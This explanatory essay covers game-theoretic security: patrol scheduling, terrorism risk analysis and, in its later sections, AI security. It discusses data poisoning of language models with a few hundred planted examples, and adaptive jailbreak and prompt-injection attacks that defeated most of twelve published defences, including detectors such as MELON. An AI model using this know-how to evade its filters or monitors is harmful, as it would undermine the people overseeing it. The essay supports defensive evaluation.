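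Wildlife rangers have far more attacks to learn from. In Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda, they remove over a thousand snares a year. In another Ugandan park, the same researchers ran an eight-month test in 27 areas, using a model trained on past patrols to predict the threat in each. Rangers found ten times as many snares per kilometre where the model predicted a high threat as where it predicted a low one. Past attacks can be a useful guide when there are many of them and the attackers don't all move as soon as patrols change.

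Supporters of the method also say it saves money. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) puts the saving to the US government at over $100 million. Milind Tambe, a co-author, helped build the programs. The studies cited for this figure come largely from economists at CREATE, the University of Southern California research centre that produced ARMOR and PROTECT. The Department of Homeland Security paid for both the centre's research and its estimates of the research's value.

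*Centers of Excellence Landscape III* (von Winterfeldt, Rose and colleagues, 2022) lists the centre's median estimates of net benefit as $530 million for IRIS, $35.5 million for PROTECT and $29 million for ARMOR. IRIS accounts for almost nine-tenths of the total.

Maya (2019), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis of Tools, Technologies, and Knowledge Products (TTKPs)*, estimates that ARMOR has an annual benefit of $3.18 million, about 95% of which is savings on staff. The airport would need two patrol teams with ARMOR instead of four without it, at the same level of risk. Most of the rest is the value of extra drug seizures. The estimate includes no benefit from prevented attacks, and it assumes that two teams scheduled with ARMOR are as effective as four without it, which is roughly what a sceptic would want to see tested.

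For the air marshals, Farrow and von Winterfeldt (2020) assumed rational behaviour so that they could value relative gains in security without knowing the absolute level (*Retrospective Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies*). They report large uncertainty about how far risk fell.

That absolute level is in doubt for the air marshals as a whole. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found that the Transportation Security Administration, which runs the service, had no data on the marshals' effectiveness and did not measure deterrence. A month later, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security published *FAMS' Contribution to Aviation Transportation Security is Questionable* (2017). Both reviews assessed the marshals, not the scheduling program, and a program may well spread marshals across flights in the best possible way even if they achieve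 little. But it is hard to believe that the scheduling produces half a billion dollars of benefit when nobody has measured the benefit of the marshals themselves.

### Reviewers in place of patrols

Kim and colleagues propose using the same games to protect AI systems during training, evaluation and deployment. Their paper is a research agenda, with no experiments or numerical payoffs.

In training, the attackers are people who plant harmful examples in the data, for instance paid annotators who deliberately reward bad answers. The defender can check only part of the data and commits to a random auditing policy. Kim and colleagues cite research in which around 250 planted examples were enough to corrupt a model during its early training, even as models and datasets grew. A defender who inspects a random 1% of a dataset has a 92% chance of looking at one or more of the 250, but 1% of a billion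 documents is ten million inspections. If auditors recognise only one in ten of the planted examples they inspect, the chance of catching any falls to 22%. The game is meant to produce a policy that concentrates inspections where corruption would do the most damage, while keeping enough randomness that attackers can't simply avoid them.

For evaluation, Kim and colleagues treat subject areas such as coding, medicine and law as the targets and reviewers as the guards. A model may make more mistakes in coding but more harmful ones in medicine. With one reviewer and two areas, the calculation would be the same as for the inspector and the two channels. At deployment, the defender decides which model handles which task. The more reliable models cost more and can't do everything, so the defender has to take both limits into account.

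Kim and colleagues' proposal is less convincing when they use the adversary to represent nature as well as an attacker. A model's mistakes do not move from medicine to law when reviewers start checking medicine. The organisation would do better to estimate the failure rate in each area, multiply it by the harm and send reviewers where they would prevent the most harm. If it treated the mistakes as an opponent's moves, it would choose the 5/7 defence, with a loss of 2.86, when it could have had a loss of 1.0. Planning for the worst case is still reasonable if nobody has any idea where the mistakes are, but that is a reason to sample them. The game is suited to modelling people who deliberately look for the areas that reviewers neglect.

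Kim and colleagues accept that attackers won't know an auditing policy in full. But they argue that attackers can often learn part of it, such as whose work gets rechecked, and that a policy designed for an attacker who knows everything should also work against one who knows less.

### Making an attack not worth the effort

Assigning inspectors and reviewers means dividing a fixed budget, but a company can also choose how large the budget is. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, ask how much a company should spend to make attackers give up.

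They first consider a company that keeps finding and repairing weaknesses. The company will eventually block every possible attack if the number of attacks is finite, each has at least some minimum chance of being discovered in every round of testing, and repairs work and last. With 10,000 possible attacks and a 1% chance of finding each one per round, about 1,220 rounds are enough to be 95% sure of having found them all. But longer conversations and new tools make new attacks possible. If the number of possible attacks keeps growing without limit, the company may eventually block each one and still have some open weakness at every moment.

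Majumdar and Chavan therefore model a race to find a weakness. The defender finds and fixes it at rate m. If the attacker finds the weakness first, the attack works until the defender repairs the damage, which happens at rate μ and so takes 1/μ on average. The attacker gains v per unit of time that the attack works, loses c per unit of effort, and finds weaknesses at a rate of r per unit of effort. The attacker sees m and μ before deciding how much effort to make.

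A small amount of effort a gives the attacker a chance of about r × a/m of winning the race. The prize is v/μ on average, and the effort costs c × a. Even the first bit of effort is not worth making if

m × μ ≥ v × r/c

An attacker's returns diminish with effort, so an attacker who would gain nothing from the first bit of effort does not attack. The defender can deter the attacker in this way by finding weaknesses faster, repairing damage faster, or both. The most efficient mix depends on the resources each requires.

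In their main illustration, the defender starts with m and μ both equal to 1, the attacker's v is 4, and r and c are both 1, so the product of the two rates has to reach 4. The defender loses 8 for each unit of time that an attack works. The table shows three cases, with costs and losses in the same arbitrary units. The last column gives the chance that the attacker wins the race when the defender spends the best amount.

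| Case | Total cost with no new spending | Cheapest deterrence | Lowest total cost | Chance of a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster finding costs 0.6 per unit, faster repair 1.2 | 4.00 | 1.59 | 1.59 | 0% |
| Faster finding costs 1.5 per unit, faster repair 2 | 4.00 | 3.43 | 3.03 | 33% |
| As in the top row, but the attacker's effort costs an eighth as much | 6.59 | 7.80 | 4.10 | 73% |

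In the top row, the defender should pay for deterrence. In the middle row, deterrence would still cost less overall than doing nothing, but the defender has the lowest total cost by spending less and accepting a one in three chance of a successful attack. When effort costs the attacker very little, deterrence costs more than the harm it prevents, so the defender spends only on faster repair and accepts that most attacks will briefly succeed.

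The game value here is the lowest total cost, including the defender's spending. It is more useful for budgeting than the chance of a successful attack, which would make the defender in the bottom row look incompetent. Majumdar and Chavan describe their parameters as illustrative and did not fit them to data on real attacks, so a company could not take its security budget from the table. The general lesson that cheaper attacks can make deterrence not worth the money doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

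### Payoffs nobody can yet estimate

Engineers can sometimes calculate a game value from the physical equations that describe how a system responds. *Safety Certificates for Systems under Attack via Stackelberg Set Games* (Athanasopoulos, Laverty and colleagues, 2026) does this for frequency control in an electricity grid when an attacker feeds in false data. The defender chooses a safe range for the system, and the attacker, who sees that choice, picks the most damaging interference within a set limit. If the resulting margin is zero or more, the controller can keep the system in the safe range whatever the attacker does within the limit.

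Nobody has equations like that for the harm done by a corrupted language model. Kim and colleagues list the payoffs for data audits among the open problems, because a defender would need to know how much a planted example changes a model's later behaviour. Existing methods for tracing such effects would have to cope with noisy data, annotators who work together and datasets that change over time. For evaluation, the payoffs need to reflect rare disasters as well as average errors, and rare disasters are hard to quantify even roughly. Wrong estimates can increase the defender's losses. If an unguarded attack on channel A caused a loss of 20, a company that had estimated 10 and guarded A with probability 5/7 would lose 5.71 on average. With the right figure, it could have kept the average loss to 3.33.

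How much protection a reviewer provides is also unknown. A police dog team is either at an airport terminal or not, and experts have some idea of what it can detect. But human reviewers, weaker models and automated tests all miss different things, and Kim and colleagues know of no unified way to represent them as guards in one game. The risks of each model on each task are often unknown at deployment, so the defender would have to learn them while the system is in use.

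The attacker's side is even harder to estimate. To use the deterrence threshold, a company needs to know what a successful attack is worth to the attacker (v), how quickly effort turns into a working attack and what that effort costs. Logs of jailbreaks and red-team attempts provide some evidence about effort, but mostly from people who were curious or were paid a salary to try. An attacker with a v of 8 will still attack a defender who spends just enough to deter one with a v of 4, and will succeed 29% of the time. For someone who wants to cause harm for its own sake, it isn't even clear what units v should be in.

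Finally, the list of targets may be incomplete, and a game value covers only the targets on the list. An airport has a known number of terminals, but people use language models for an open-ended range of tasks, and some weaknesses appear only when several models or tools work together. If the company with two channels had overlooked a third with a loss of 6, an attacker who found it would cause that loss, which is more than twice the value the company had calculated. If the company had known about the third channel, the same single inspector could have kept the loss to 3.87.

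## Whether an attacker's choices can be given probabilities

To calculate a game value, a defender has to know what the attacker wants, but defenders often know little about this. In 2004, the president ordered the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess the risk of bioterrorism regularly. Rather than calculate a game value, DHS treated a terrorist's choices as uncertain events with probabilities, much as an engineer treats the failure of a pump.

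A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the first assessment. Its 2008 report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, criticised the department for modelling terrorists' decisions as random events that did not depend on the consequences. *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010) defended the use of probabilities, and two members of the committee, Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox, wrote a rebuttal.

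### The case for expert probabilities

Ezell and colleagues start from a formula that is common in homeland security:

risk = P(A) × P(S|A) × C

Analysts call the probability of an attack, P(A), the threat; the probability that an attack succeeds if it happens, P(S|A), the vulnerability; and the loss from a successful attack, C, the consequence. Suppose experts put the chance of a certain attack this year at 5% and its chance of success at 40%, and a successful attack would kill 1,000 people. Multiplying these gives a risk of 20 expected deaths. A countermeasure that halved the chance of success would prevent ten of those expected deaths, and officials could compare this with how many the same money would prevent elsewhere.

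Most people on both sides agree that P(A) is the hardest of the three to estimate. Ezell and colleagues argue that experts can still estimate it usefully. They treat every probability as a degree of belief, so an analyst who gives an attack a 10% chance is reporting a judgment about the evidence and need not assume that terrorists choose at random.

They concede that absolute probabilities are very difficult to judge, but say comparisons are easier. An expert may be unable to say how likely a nuclear attack is in the next ten years, but can judge that a "dirty bomb" with radioactive material from a hospital is more likely than a home-made nuclear device, because the dirty bomb is technically simpler.

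Numbers are also clearer than words. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour, but the State Department understood it to mean much lower odds. When Kent polled the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%. But this range also shows how much experts with the same evidence can disagree.

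Ezell and colleagues' most important premise for this dispute is that all probabilities depend on what the person judging them knows, and that terrorism is not fundamentally different from natural hazards in this respect. To account for the attacker's reaction, they propose that analysts estimate the chance of an attack given the present defences, then estimate it again when the defences change. For example, protecting airliners against shoulder-fired missiles should make terrorists less likely to use these missiles. But since it is next to impossible to know whether terrorists have noticed a new defence, Ezell and colleagues would show officials both the old risk and the revised one.

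### An estimate the attacker can act on

Brown and Cox (2011) reject that last premise in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. An attacker can read the defender's estimate and act on it, whereas a geologist's published forecast doesn't change how likely an earthquake is.

Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they probably wouldn't work, so he carries out the third. The experts' estimate is self-defeating because the attacks they rank as most likely will not happen, whatever order they choose.

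Another attacker has no idea what would work, so he carries out whichever attack the defender's analysis rates as most likely to succeed. The estimate is then self-fulfilling, so a random ranking would have predicted his attack as well as the experts' ranking did.

A defender can avoid both problems by keeping the estimate secret, although an attacker may be able to infer some of it from visible defences. Secrecy doesn't stop the attacker from choosing when to attack. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who waits for a day when the chance of success is at least p. Suppose each day's chance is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100%. An attacker who waits for at least 50% will wait two days on average and succeed 75% of the time, while one who waits for at least 90% will wait ten days on average and succeed 95% of the time. The defences are the same in both cases, so P(S|A), which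 is supposed to measure the target's vulnerability, also depends on the attacker's patience.

### Two plans and a million lives

In Brown and Cox's main example, the attacker never sees the defender's analysis. He can carry out only one of two plans, and both sides know that plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B 60%. A successful attack kills a million people if the defender has done nothing. The defender can guard heavily against one plan, which cuts deaths from that plan to 100,000, or split its budget, which cuts deaths from either plan to 200,000. The attacker wants only to succeed and doesn't care how many people he kills.

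If the attacker has to choose on this information, he picks B. Guarding B then saves an expected 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives, while splitting the budget saves 0.6 × 800,000 = 480,000. The defender should therefore guard B, as a standard analysis would recommend.

Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that he learns it would, in which case he uses B and is certain to succeed. Otherwise he falls back on A, with its 30% chance. The expected numbers of lives saved are

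guard B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000

split: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

Splitting is now better by 36,000 lives, although the plans and the defences are the same as before. The research has this effect only because it can change which plan the attacker chooses. If it could only move B's chance of success to 40% or 80%, and A's to 25% or 35%, B would still be the better plan whatever he found, and the defender should still guard it.

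If the attacker can research both plans, he attacks only when at least one would work. Brown and Cox assume that he chooses A if both would work. He then uses A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and otherwise stays at home. The table gives the expected deaths in each case.

| What the attacker can find out | No defence | Guard A | Guard B | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
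| Nothing | 600,000 | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 720,000 | 612,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan would work | 720,000 | 450,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who doesn't know which row applies can't settle on one probability for each plan. Brown and Cox recommend listing all the probabilities that fit what the defender does know, which they call an uncertainty set, and choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss. In the table, that defence is splitting the budget, which has a worst-case expected loss of 144,000, compared with 342,000 for guarding B.

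If the attacker turns out to be unable to do any research, the cautious choice of splitting leads to 60,000 more deaths than guarding B. A defender who thought there was only a 10% chance that the attacker could research both plans, and otherwise expected no research, would do better to guard B. The expected deaths would be about 88,000, compared with 122,000 for splitting. Splitting becomes the better choice once that chance is above about 23%. But a defender who reasons like this has put a probability on something about the attacker, which is what Ezell and colleagues wanted to do.

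The formula also works in this example if the inputs are right. When the attacker can research B, the risk without any defence is 0.6 × 1 × 1,000,000 for plan B plus 0.4 × 0.3 × 1,000,000 for plan A, or 720,000. An analyst who corrected the attack probabilities but left B's chance of success at 60% would get 480,000, which is a third too low. So the example shows that experts can't supply good attack probabilities without working out what the attacker may learn and what he would do with it, not that such probabilities are meaningless. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model this, but object that the standard method leaves it out.

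### When the attacker can research everything

Brown and Cox also claim, based on the example, that the risk to the defender is lowest when the attacker can research both plans, since he will then sometimes discover that neither is worth trying.

The chance of an attack does fall, from 1 to 0.72. But every attack now succeeds, whereas before only 60% did. Without any defence, the expected deaths are

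no research: 1 × 0.6 × 1,000,000 = 600,000

research on both plans: 0.72 × 1 × 1,000,000 = 720,000

Expected deaths therefore rise by a fifth, or from 60,000 to 144,000 if the defender uses the best defence in each case. The claim is true if risk means the chance that somebody attacks, but false if risk means expected loss, which Brown and Cox tell the defender to minimise in the same example.

No attacker could have a higher chance of success here than 0.72, which is the chance that at least one plan works. The extra research prevents only attacks that would have failed. Preventing them could still help the defender, since a failed attack may cause panic and expense. Without any defence, though, each failed attack would have to be as bad as 300,000 deaths before the defender was better off facing the fully informed attacker.

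Brown and Cox also suggest that a defender should make attacks look less attractive, for instance by revealing credible information about its research and countermeasures. This advice doesn't depend on the mistaken claim. If the defender could convince the attacker that plan B was less likely to work than plan A, the attacker would switch to A, and the expected deaths without any other defence would halve to 300,000. The defender gains because the attacker gives up his better plan, whereas research on both plans helps him find that plan.

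### What past attacks leave out

Records of past attacks can give misleading probabilities, though they may seem a safer source than expert opinion. Brown and Cox show how with made-up records for two different plans, again called A and B.

| Attackers | Successes with A | Successes with B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
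| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

The defender has only the bottom row, in which A looks about four times as likely to succeed. The attackers know the other two rows, which show that B succeeds about twice as often for both elite and ordinary attackers. A has the better overall record only because elite attackers have mostly used it. If the defender blocked A completely and everyone switched to B with the same success rates, successful attacks would rise from 615 to about 1,029.

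The example is a little contrived. The 91% comes from only 11 attacks, and elite attackers who knew that B worked so much better would be unlikely to have chosen A a thousand times unless it had some other advantage. Still, a defender who saw only the totals could easily make things worse while appearing to fix the weakest point.

Ezell responded in a letter that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know when they judge the probability of an attack. Brown and Cox (2011) reply in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts can't consider something only the terrorists know. Ezell also complained that toy examples don't prove the alternative methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox reply that one small example is enough to disprove a general claim. They are right, and this defeats the claim that attackers can be handled just like earthquakes.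 But a small example doesn't show how often real assessments have led to bad decisions, and neither side offers much evidence on that.

Brown and Cox cite evidence that experts are poor at predicting political events and conflicts in general. They also quote an evaluation of a US military crisis-forecasting system with a target of 80% accuracy. Simple models that relied mainly on what had happened in the previous period came close to the target, but they were useless in practice because they missed every new conflict and every end to an old one. An attack forecast could have the same fault, since a model that always predicts no attack will be right on most days.

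### Treating the attacker's choice as a choice

In *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*, Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2010) propose a compromise in which analysts keep probabilities for things nobody chooses but model the attacker's actions as choices. Parnell had chaired the committee that criticised the DHS. In their "defender-attacker-defender" model, the defender prepares, the attacker observes those preparations and picks an attack, and the defender then tries to limit the damage. Analysts still estimate the attacker's capabilities, the target's vulnerability and the consequences with standard methods, but experts no longer need to judge P(A) directly, because the model calculates which attack would best serve the attacker.

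Parnell gives two reasons for the change in Newswise's *risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk*. Treating an adversary's decisions as chance events can put the risks in the wrong order, and it may make the total too low. Suppose a terrorist group can use germ X, which would kill 100 people on average, or germ Y, which would kill 300. If experts give X an 80% chance of being the group's choice and Y a 20% chance, the standard ranking is

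X: 0.8 × 100 = 80

Y: 0.2 × 300 = 60

Suppose experts give a group an 80% chance of choosing X, which would kill 100 people, and a 20% chance of choosing Y, which would kill 300. The standard method ranks X first and gives a total of 140 expected deaths. If the group wants to kill as many people as possible, it will choose Y, so Y should rank first and the expected deaths are 300. The standard total will be too low for such a group unless the experts are certain it will choose Y, because any average of 100 and 300 is less than 300. But if the group prefers X because it is easier to handle, the expected deaths are 100 and the standard total is too high. The new method, which predicts the choice from the group's goals, therefore gives a better ranking only if the analyst is right about those goals. *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* illustrates the method with invented data.

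An appendix to the National Academies report describes a related model for finding the defences that minimise the maximum risk. It says the wider approach had support from more than a hundred studies of vulnerable infrastructure done since 2001 by staff and students at the Naval Postgraduate School, where Brown worked. Such studies can reveal weak points in a power grid, but not whether terrorists would choose to attack them.

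In *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, Merrick and Parnell (2011) applied several methods to the same example problem, screening shipping containers for radioactive material. The methods included decision trees, game theory, and event trees, which assign a probability to each step of an attack. They concluded that estimating the probabilities of an attacker's decisions is a complex task for experts, especially when the attacker adapts to the defence.

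A simple version with two ports shows why. Suppose smugglers are equally likely to use either port, and the defender equips one port with scanners that stop 80% of the dangerous shipments passing through it. An analyst who leaves the probabilities at 50% will calculate that the risk has fallen by 40%. But if the smugglers notice the scanners and all move to the other port, the risk has not fallen at all.

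Ezell and colleagues would have the analyst estimate the probabilities again, which would fix the problem for one new defence. But an agency choosing among 20 defences against 10 kinds of attack would need 200 probabilities, and experts would have to judge how the attacker would respond to defences that nobody has built yet. Merrick and Parnell find that modelling the attacker's decision makes this easier by dividing the judgment into smaller parts, and that it also shows explicitly how the risk moves when the defence changes.

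### Calculating the chance of a hijacking

One of those methods, adversarial risk analysis, produces an attack probability without asking experts to guess it directly. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, developed it partly because most game theory assumes that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, which they consider unrealistic for terrorism, where both sides try to hide them. The defender instead estimates a range for everything it doesn't know about the attacker, such as how much he values success and how likely he thinks it is. A computer draws one value from each range, finds the attacker's best choice given those values, and repeats this thousands of times. The probability of an attack is the share of draws in which it is the attacker's best choice.

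In their main example, the DHS decides whether to put undercover marshals on all flights over the US, and terrorists decide whether to attempt a hijacking without knowing the DHS's choice. In one draw, the terrorists might value a successful hijacking at 90, a failed one at 0 and staying at home at 20. They might put their chance of success at 25% with marshals on board and 75% without, and the chance of marshals at 50%. Their overall chance of success is then 50%, so they attack, because an attempt is worth 45 to them and staying at home only 20. In another draw, staying at home might be worth 40 and they might be 90% sure of marshals, with the other values unchanged. An attempt is then worth only 27, so they stay at home.

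Rios and Rios Insua assume that the terrorists belong to one of two classes, with different aims and beliefs. The first class has a probability of 0.8 and attacks in 84% of 10,000 draws. The second has a probability of 0.2 and attacks in 39%. The overall probability of an attempted attack is therefore 0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.39, or 0.75.

The department then uses this probability in an ordinary decision about whether to use marshals. It rates each outcome from 0 to 100, including the cost of the marshals, and believes a hijacking would succeed 10% of the time with marshals and 80% without. With an attack probability of 0.75, the expected score is 74.0 with marshals and 45.9 without.

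The figure of 0.75 depends on many assumptions, but the decision is much less sensitive to them. On the department's own ratings, marshals are the better choice whenever the probability of an attempt is above about 31%. Even if all the terrorists belonged to the second class, the probability would be 39%, and the department should still use marshals. A rough probability can be good enough if it is clearly on one side of the point where the decision changes.

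The hardest part is estimating what the terrorists believe about the department. Their best choice depends on whether they expect marshals, which depends on what they think the department expects from them, and so on without end. Rios and Rios Insua continue through these layers for as long as the defender has useful information. At the next layer they assume complete ignorance, for example by treating every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. They then check whether a different assumption there would change the recommendation. If it would, the defender needs more intelligence before relying on the result.

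The method also assumes that terrorists choose whatever best serves their aims. Rios and Rios Insua cite research supporting this assumption, and say that other models of how terrorists decide could replace it. Real problems may also involve hundreds of possible decisions, which could make the calculations intractable. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance*, which applies the method to an agency monitoring suspicious websites, describes its analysis as a preliminary, theoretical step.

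Another of Rios and Rios Insua's examples shows what a defender can gain, and what it risks, by relying on a probability for the attacker's choice. The defender has divided its resources equally between two sites, and an attack on either would succeed half the time. It believes that the attacker overestimates how well Site 1 was originally protected and so will probably attack Site 2. The attacker will see any resources the defender moves, but not how much each site had before. According to the model, the defender should move 15% of its total resources from Site 1 to Site 2, after which there is a 94% chance that the attacker chooses Site 2.

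If that probability is right, the attack will fail about 63% of the time instead of 50%. But Site 1 now has only 35% of the resources, so an attacker who found out the true allocation would go there and succeed 65% of the time. With an equal division, he would have succeeded only 50% of the time, however much he knew.

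## How assumptions about the attacker's knowledge change the result

An attacker who discovers how a defender has divided its resources can do more damage than one who has to guess. To see how much more, we can return to the company with one inspector and two channels and change only what the fraudster knows. As before, an attack on an unguarded channel costs the company 10 on A (the upload page) and 4 on B (email), in thousands of dollars. The inspector guards A with probability q, and the fraudster gains whatever the company loses. In each case, the company knows what the fraudster knows and chooses the best q.

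### One inspector against four attackers

If nobody chooses the channel and failures follow the historical pattern of 10% on A and 90% on B, the company's best policy is still to guard B every day, with a loss of 1.0.

Now suppose there is a fraudster, but he knows nothing about the company and tosses a coin to pick a channel. The expected loss is then

0.5 × 10 × (1 − q) + 0.5 × 4 × q = 5 − 3 × q

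Here the company wants q as high as possible, so it guards A every day. Half of the attacks come through B and each of those loses the company 4, so the average loss is 2.0 per attack.

If the fraudster knows q but not where the inspector is today, the best defence is still to guard A with probability 5/7, which gives an expected loss of 2.86.

Finally, suppose the fraudster can see where the inspector is each morning. He always uses the other channel, so he costs the company 4 when the inspector is on A and 10 when the inspector is on B:

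4 × q + 10 × (1 − q) = 10 − 6 × q

The company again does best to guard A every day, and loses 4.0.

| What decides the channel | Best defence | Loss with the best defence | Loss with the 5/7 defence | Loss if the company always guards A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The past pattern | Always guard B | 1.00 | 2.86 | 3.60 |
| A coin toss | Always guard A | 2.00 | 2.86 | 2.00 |
| Knowledge of the probabilities | Guard A with probability 5/7 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 4.00 |
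| Sight of today's assignment | Always guard A | 4.00 | 5.71 | 4.00 |

The inspector and the channels are the same in every row, but the loss with the best defence rises from 1.0 in the top row to 4.0 in the bottom row. Two honest analysts could therefore report these different losses for the same company only because they made different assumptions about what the attacker knows.

If the fraudster can see the assignment, choosing at random is worse than always defending A, because it leaves A open to him on two days in seven. In practice he might see the assignment on only a share s of days. The 5/7 defence then loses 2.86 × (1 + s) on average, which reaches 4, the loss from always defending A, when s is 0.4. The company should therefore keep choosing at random unless the assignment leaks on more than two days in five.

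The table also shows that hiding the day's assignment reduces the company's loss by up to 1.14 per attack, from 4 to 2.86. The company gains nothing by hiding the figure of 5/7, because if it uses that figure it loses 2.86 whether or not the fraudster knows it.

### What a defender can afford to give away

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs made a similar distinction for military ciphers, arguing that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures everything about it except the key. Security engineers now apply Kerckhoffs's principle to defences in general. They assume that the attacker knows the design, and rely only on a secret that is easy to replace. For the company, the 5/7 rule is the design and each morning's random choice is the key.

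One practical reason for the principle is that staff, suppliers and researchers all learn about a design, and any of them may talk. Another is that a design is harder to replace than a key. A company that loses a key can issue a new one the same day, but replacing a design may take months, and the company may not notice that anyone has worked it out. The principle is a rule about what to assume when testing, not a claim that every attacker knows everything. A defender can still keep its design private as an extra obstacle.

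Many defences for AI models have no key. A filter that checks for malicious text, for example, is the same program every day and usually gives the same verdict on the same document. An attacker with a copy can find out in advance what it will let through, which puts him in the bottom row of the table.

How much an attacker can find out depends partly on access to the model. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three levels:

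- With full internals, or "white-box" access, the attacker has the model's structure and all the numbers set by its training, and can watch what happens inside it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this.
- With outputs and scores, the attacker can send the model any input and see how probable it rates each possible next word. The scores can show that a failed attempt came close.
- With outputs only, the attacker sees just the finished answer, as an ordinary chatbot user does.

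A threat model has to specify both the attacker's access to the model and their knowledge of the defence, because neither determines the other. An ordinary user may have read the paper that describes a company's filter, while someone with a complete copy of the model may not know that the company uses one.

An attacker can also learn by watching or trying things. A fraudster who didn't know how often the inspector guards A could watch for 30 days and typically estimate the frequency to within about 8 percentage points. This is one argument for applying Kerckhoffs's principle to chatbots, since anyone can send them a message and see the reply.

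### Twelve published defences, tested again

By 2025, researchers had proposed many defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections and reported that hardly any attacks got through. Most had tested their defence on a static attack set, a list of known attacks that testers replay unchanged. Others had used general-purpose attack programs with small compute budgets and hadn't adapted them to the defence. Both kinds of test correspond to measuring the loss in the two-channel example from an attacker who doesn't look at the defence.

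In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues, a group of 14 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, published tests of 12 of these defences against adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs or adjusts for a particular defence. Their attack programs used the defended system's response to each attempt to improve the next one. The researchers chose the kind of attack they expected to work best against each defence. They checked the successes by hand, because an attack program can learn to satisfy an automatic judge without breaking the defence.

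| Defence | Approach | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Extra text in the prompt | Above 95% |
| RPO | Extra text in the prompt | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training on examples of attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Training on examples of attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Training on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate filter | Above 90% |
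| PIGuard | Separate filter | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden test | Every case tested |
| MELON | Hidden test | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the design |

Spotlighting marks the trusted parts of a prompt so that the model pays more attention to them, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any outside text. Both defenses were tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI assistant does office tasks while reading documents that may contain hidden instructions. The benchmark's static attacks had success rates as low as 1% against these defenses, but adaptive attacks on tasks from the same benchmark succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, another defense, the attack success rate rose from a reported 2% to 96%.

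The MELON result is the most useful for judging how much the attacker's knowledge matters. MELON runs the assistant twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless task that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. It raises an alarm if the assistant takes the same action in both runs, because the instruction for that action probably came from the document rather than the user. An attack program with no information about this defense succeeded 76% of the time by learning only from its failures, and 95% of the time when given the paper and the code.

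Keeping the design secret would have stopped about one attack in five, which is much less protection than MELON's designers were counting on. The attacker achieved most of his success without being told how the defence worked, by trying an attack, observing the result and trying again.

A contest with human attackers points in the same direction. Nasr and colleagues offered $20,000 in prizes, and more than 500 people took part in 40 challenges built from AgentDojo tasks. The contestants could watch what the assistant did, but they didn't know which defences it had, if any. Together they broke every scenario, while an attack program that the researchers tested on a selection of the scenarios broke 69% of those. The contestants' 100% counts a scenario as broken if even one person succeeded, so it depends on the number of contestants as well as their skill.

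Nasr and colleagues caution against using their results to rank the defences. They followed each defence's original test where they could, so the 12 results come from several benchmarks and different kinds of attack. The figures of 71% for PIGuard and 96% for MetaSecAlign therefore don't show that PIGuard is safer.

Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it would be to break. A success rate of 96% therefore doesn't mean that 96% of real attackers would get through. They accept that filters are still worth having, since they stop some careless or opportunistic attempts. For a company whose attackers mostly copy old tricks from a forum, the static figure may be the better forecast until someone posts a new trick.

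A successful attack proves that a defence can fail, but a failed attack may only mean that the attacker wasn't good enough. Nasr and colleagues therefore think that people who propose a defence should try as hard as they can to break it, and should make it easy for others to try.

### Defences tested this way since

Most later tests show that figures from static attacks are too optimistic, though the size of the gap varies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, one of several such tests from 2026, retested PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign on a small open model, Qwen3-4B. All three did well against static attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time.

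That is well below the 71% to 96% that Nasr and colleagues found for the same three defences. The model and the attack were both different, so neither figure is wrong. An adaptive success rate measures only one attacker, and a better attacker might succeed more often. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for running such tests, found that adaptive attacks succeeded much more often than static ones against nearly all the defences it covered, and that a defence that works on one benchmark often fails on another.

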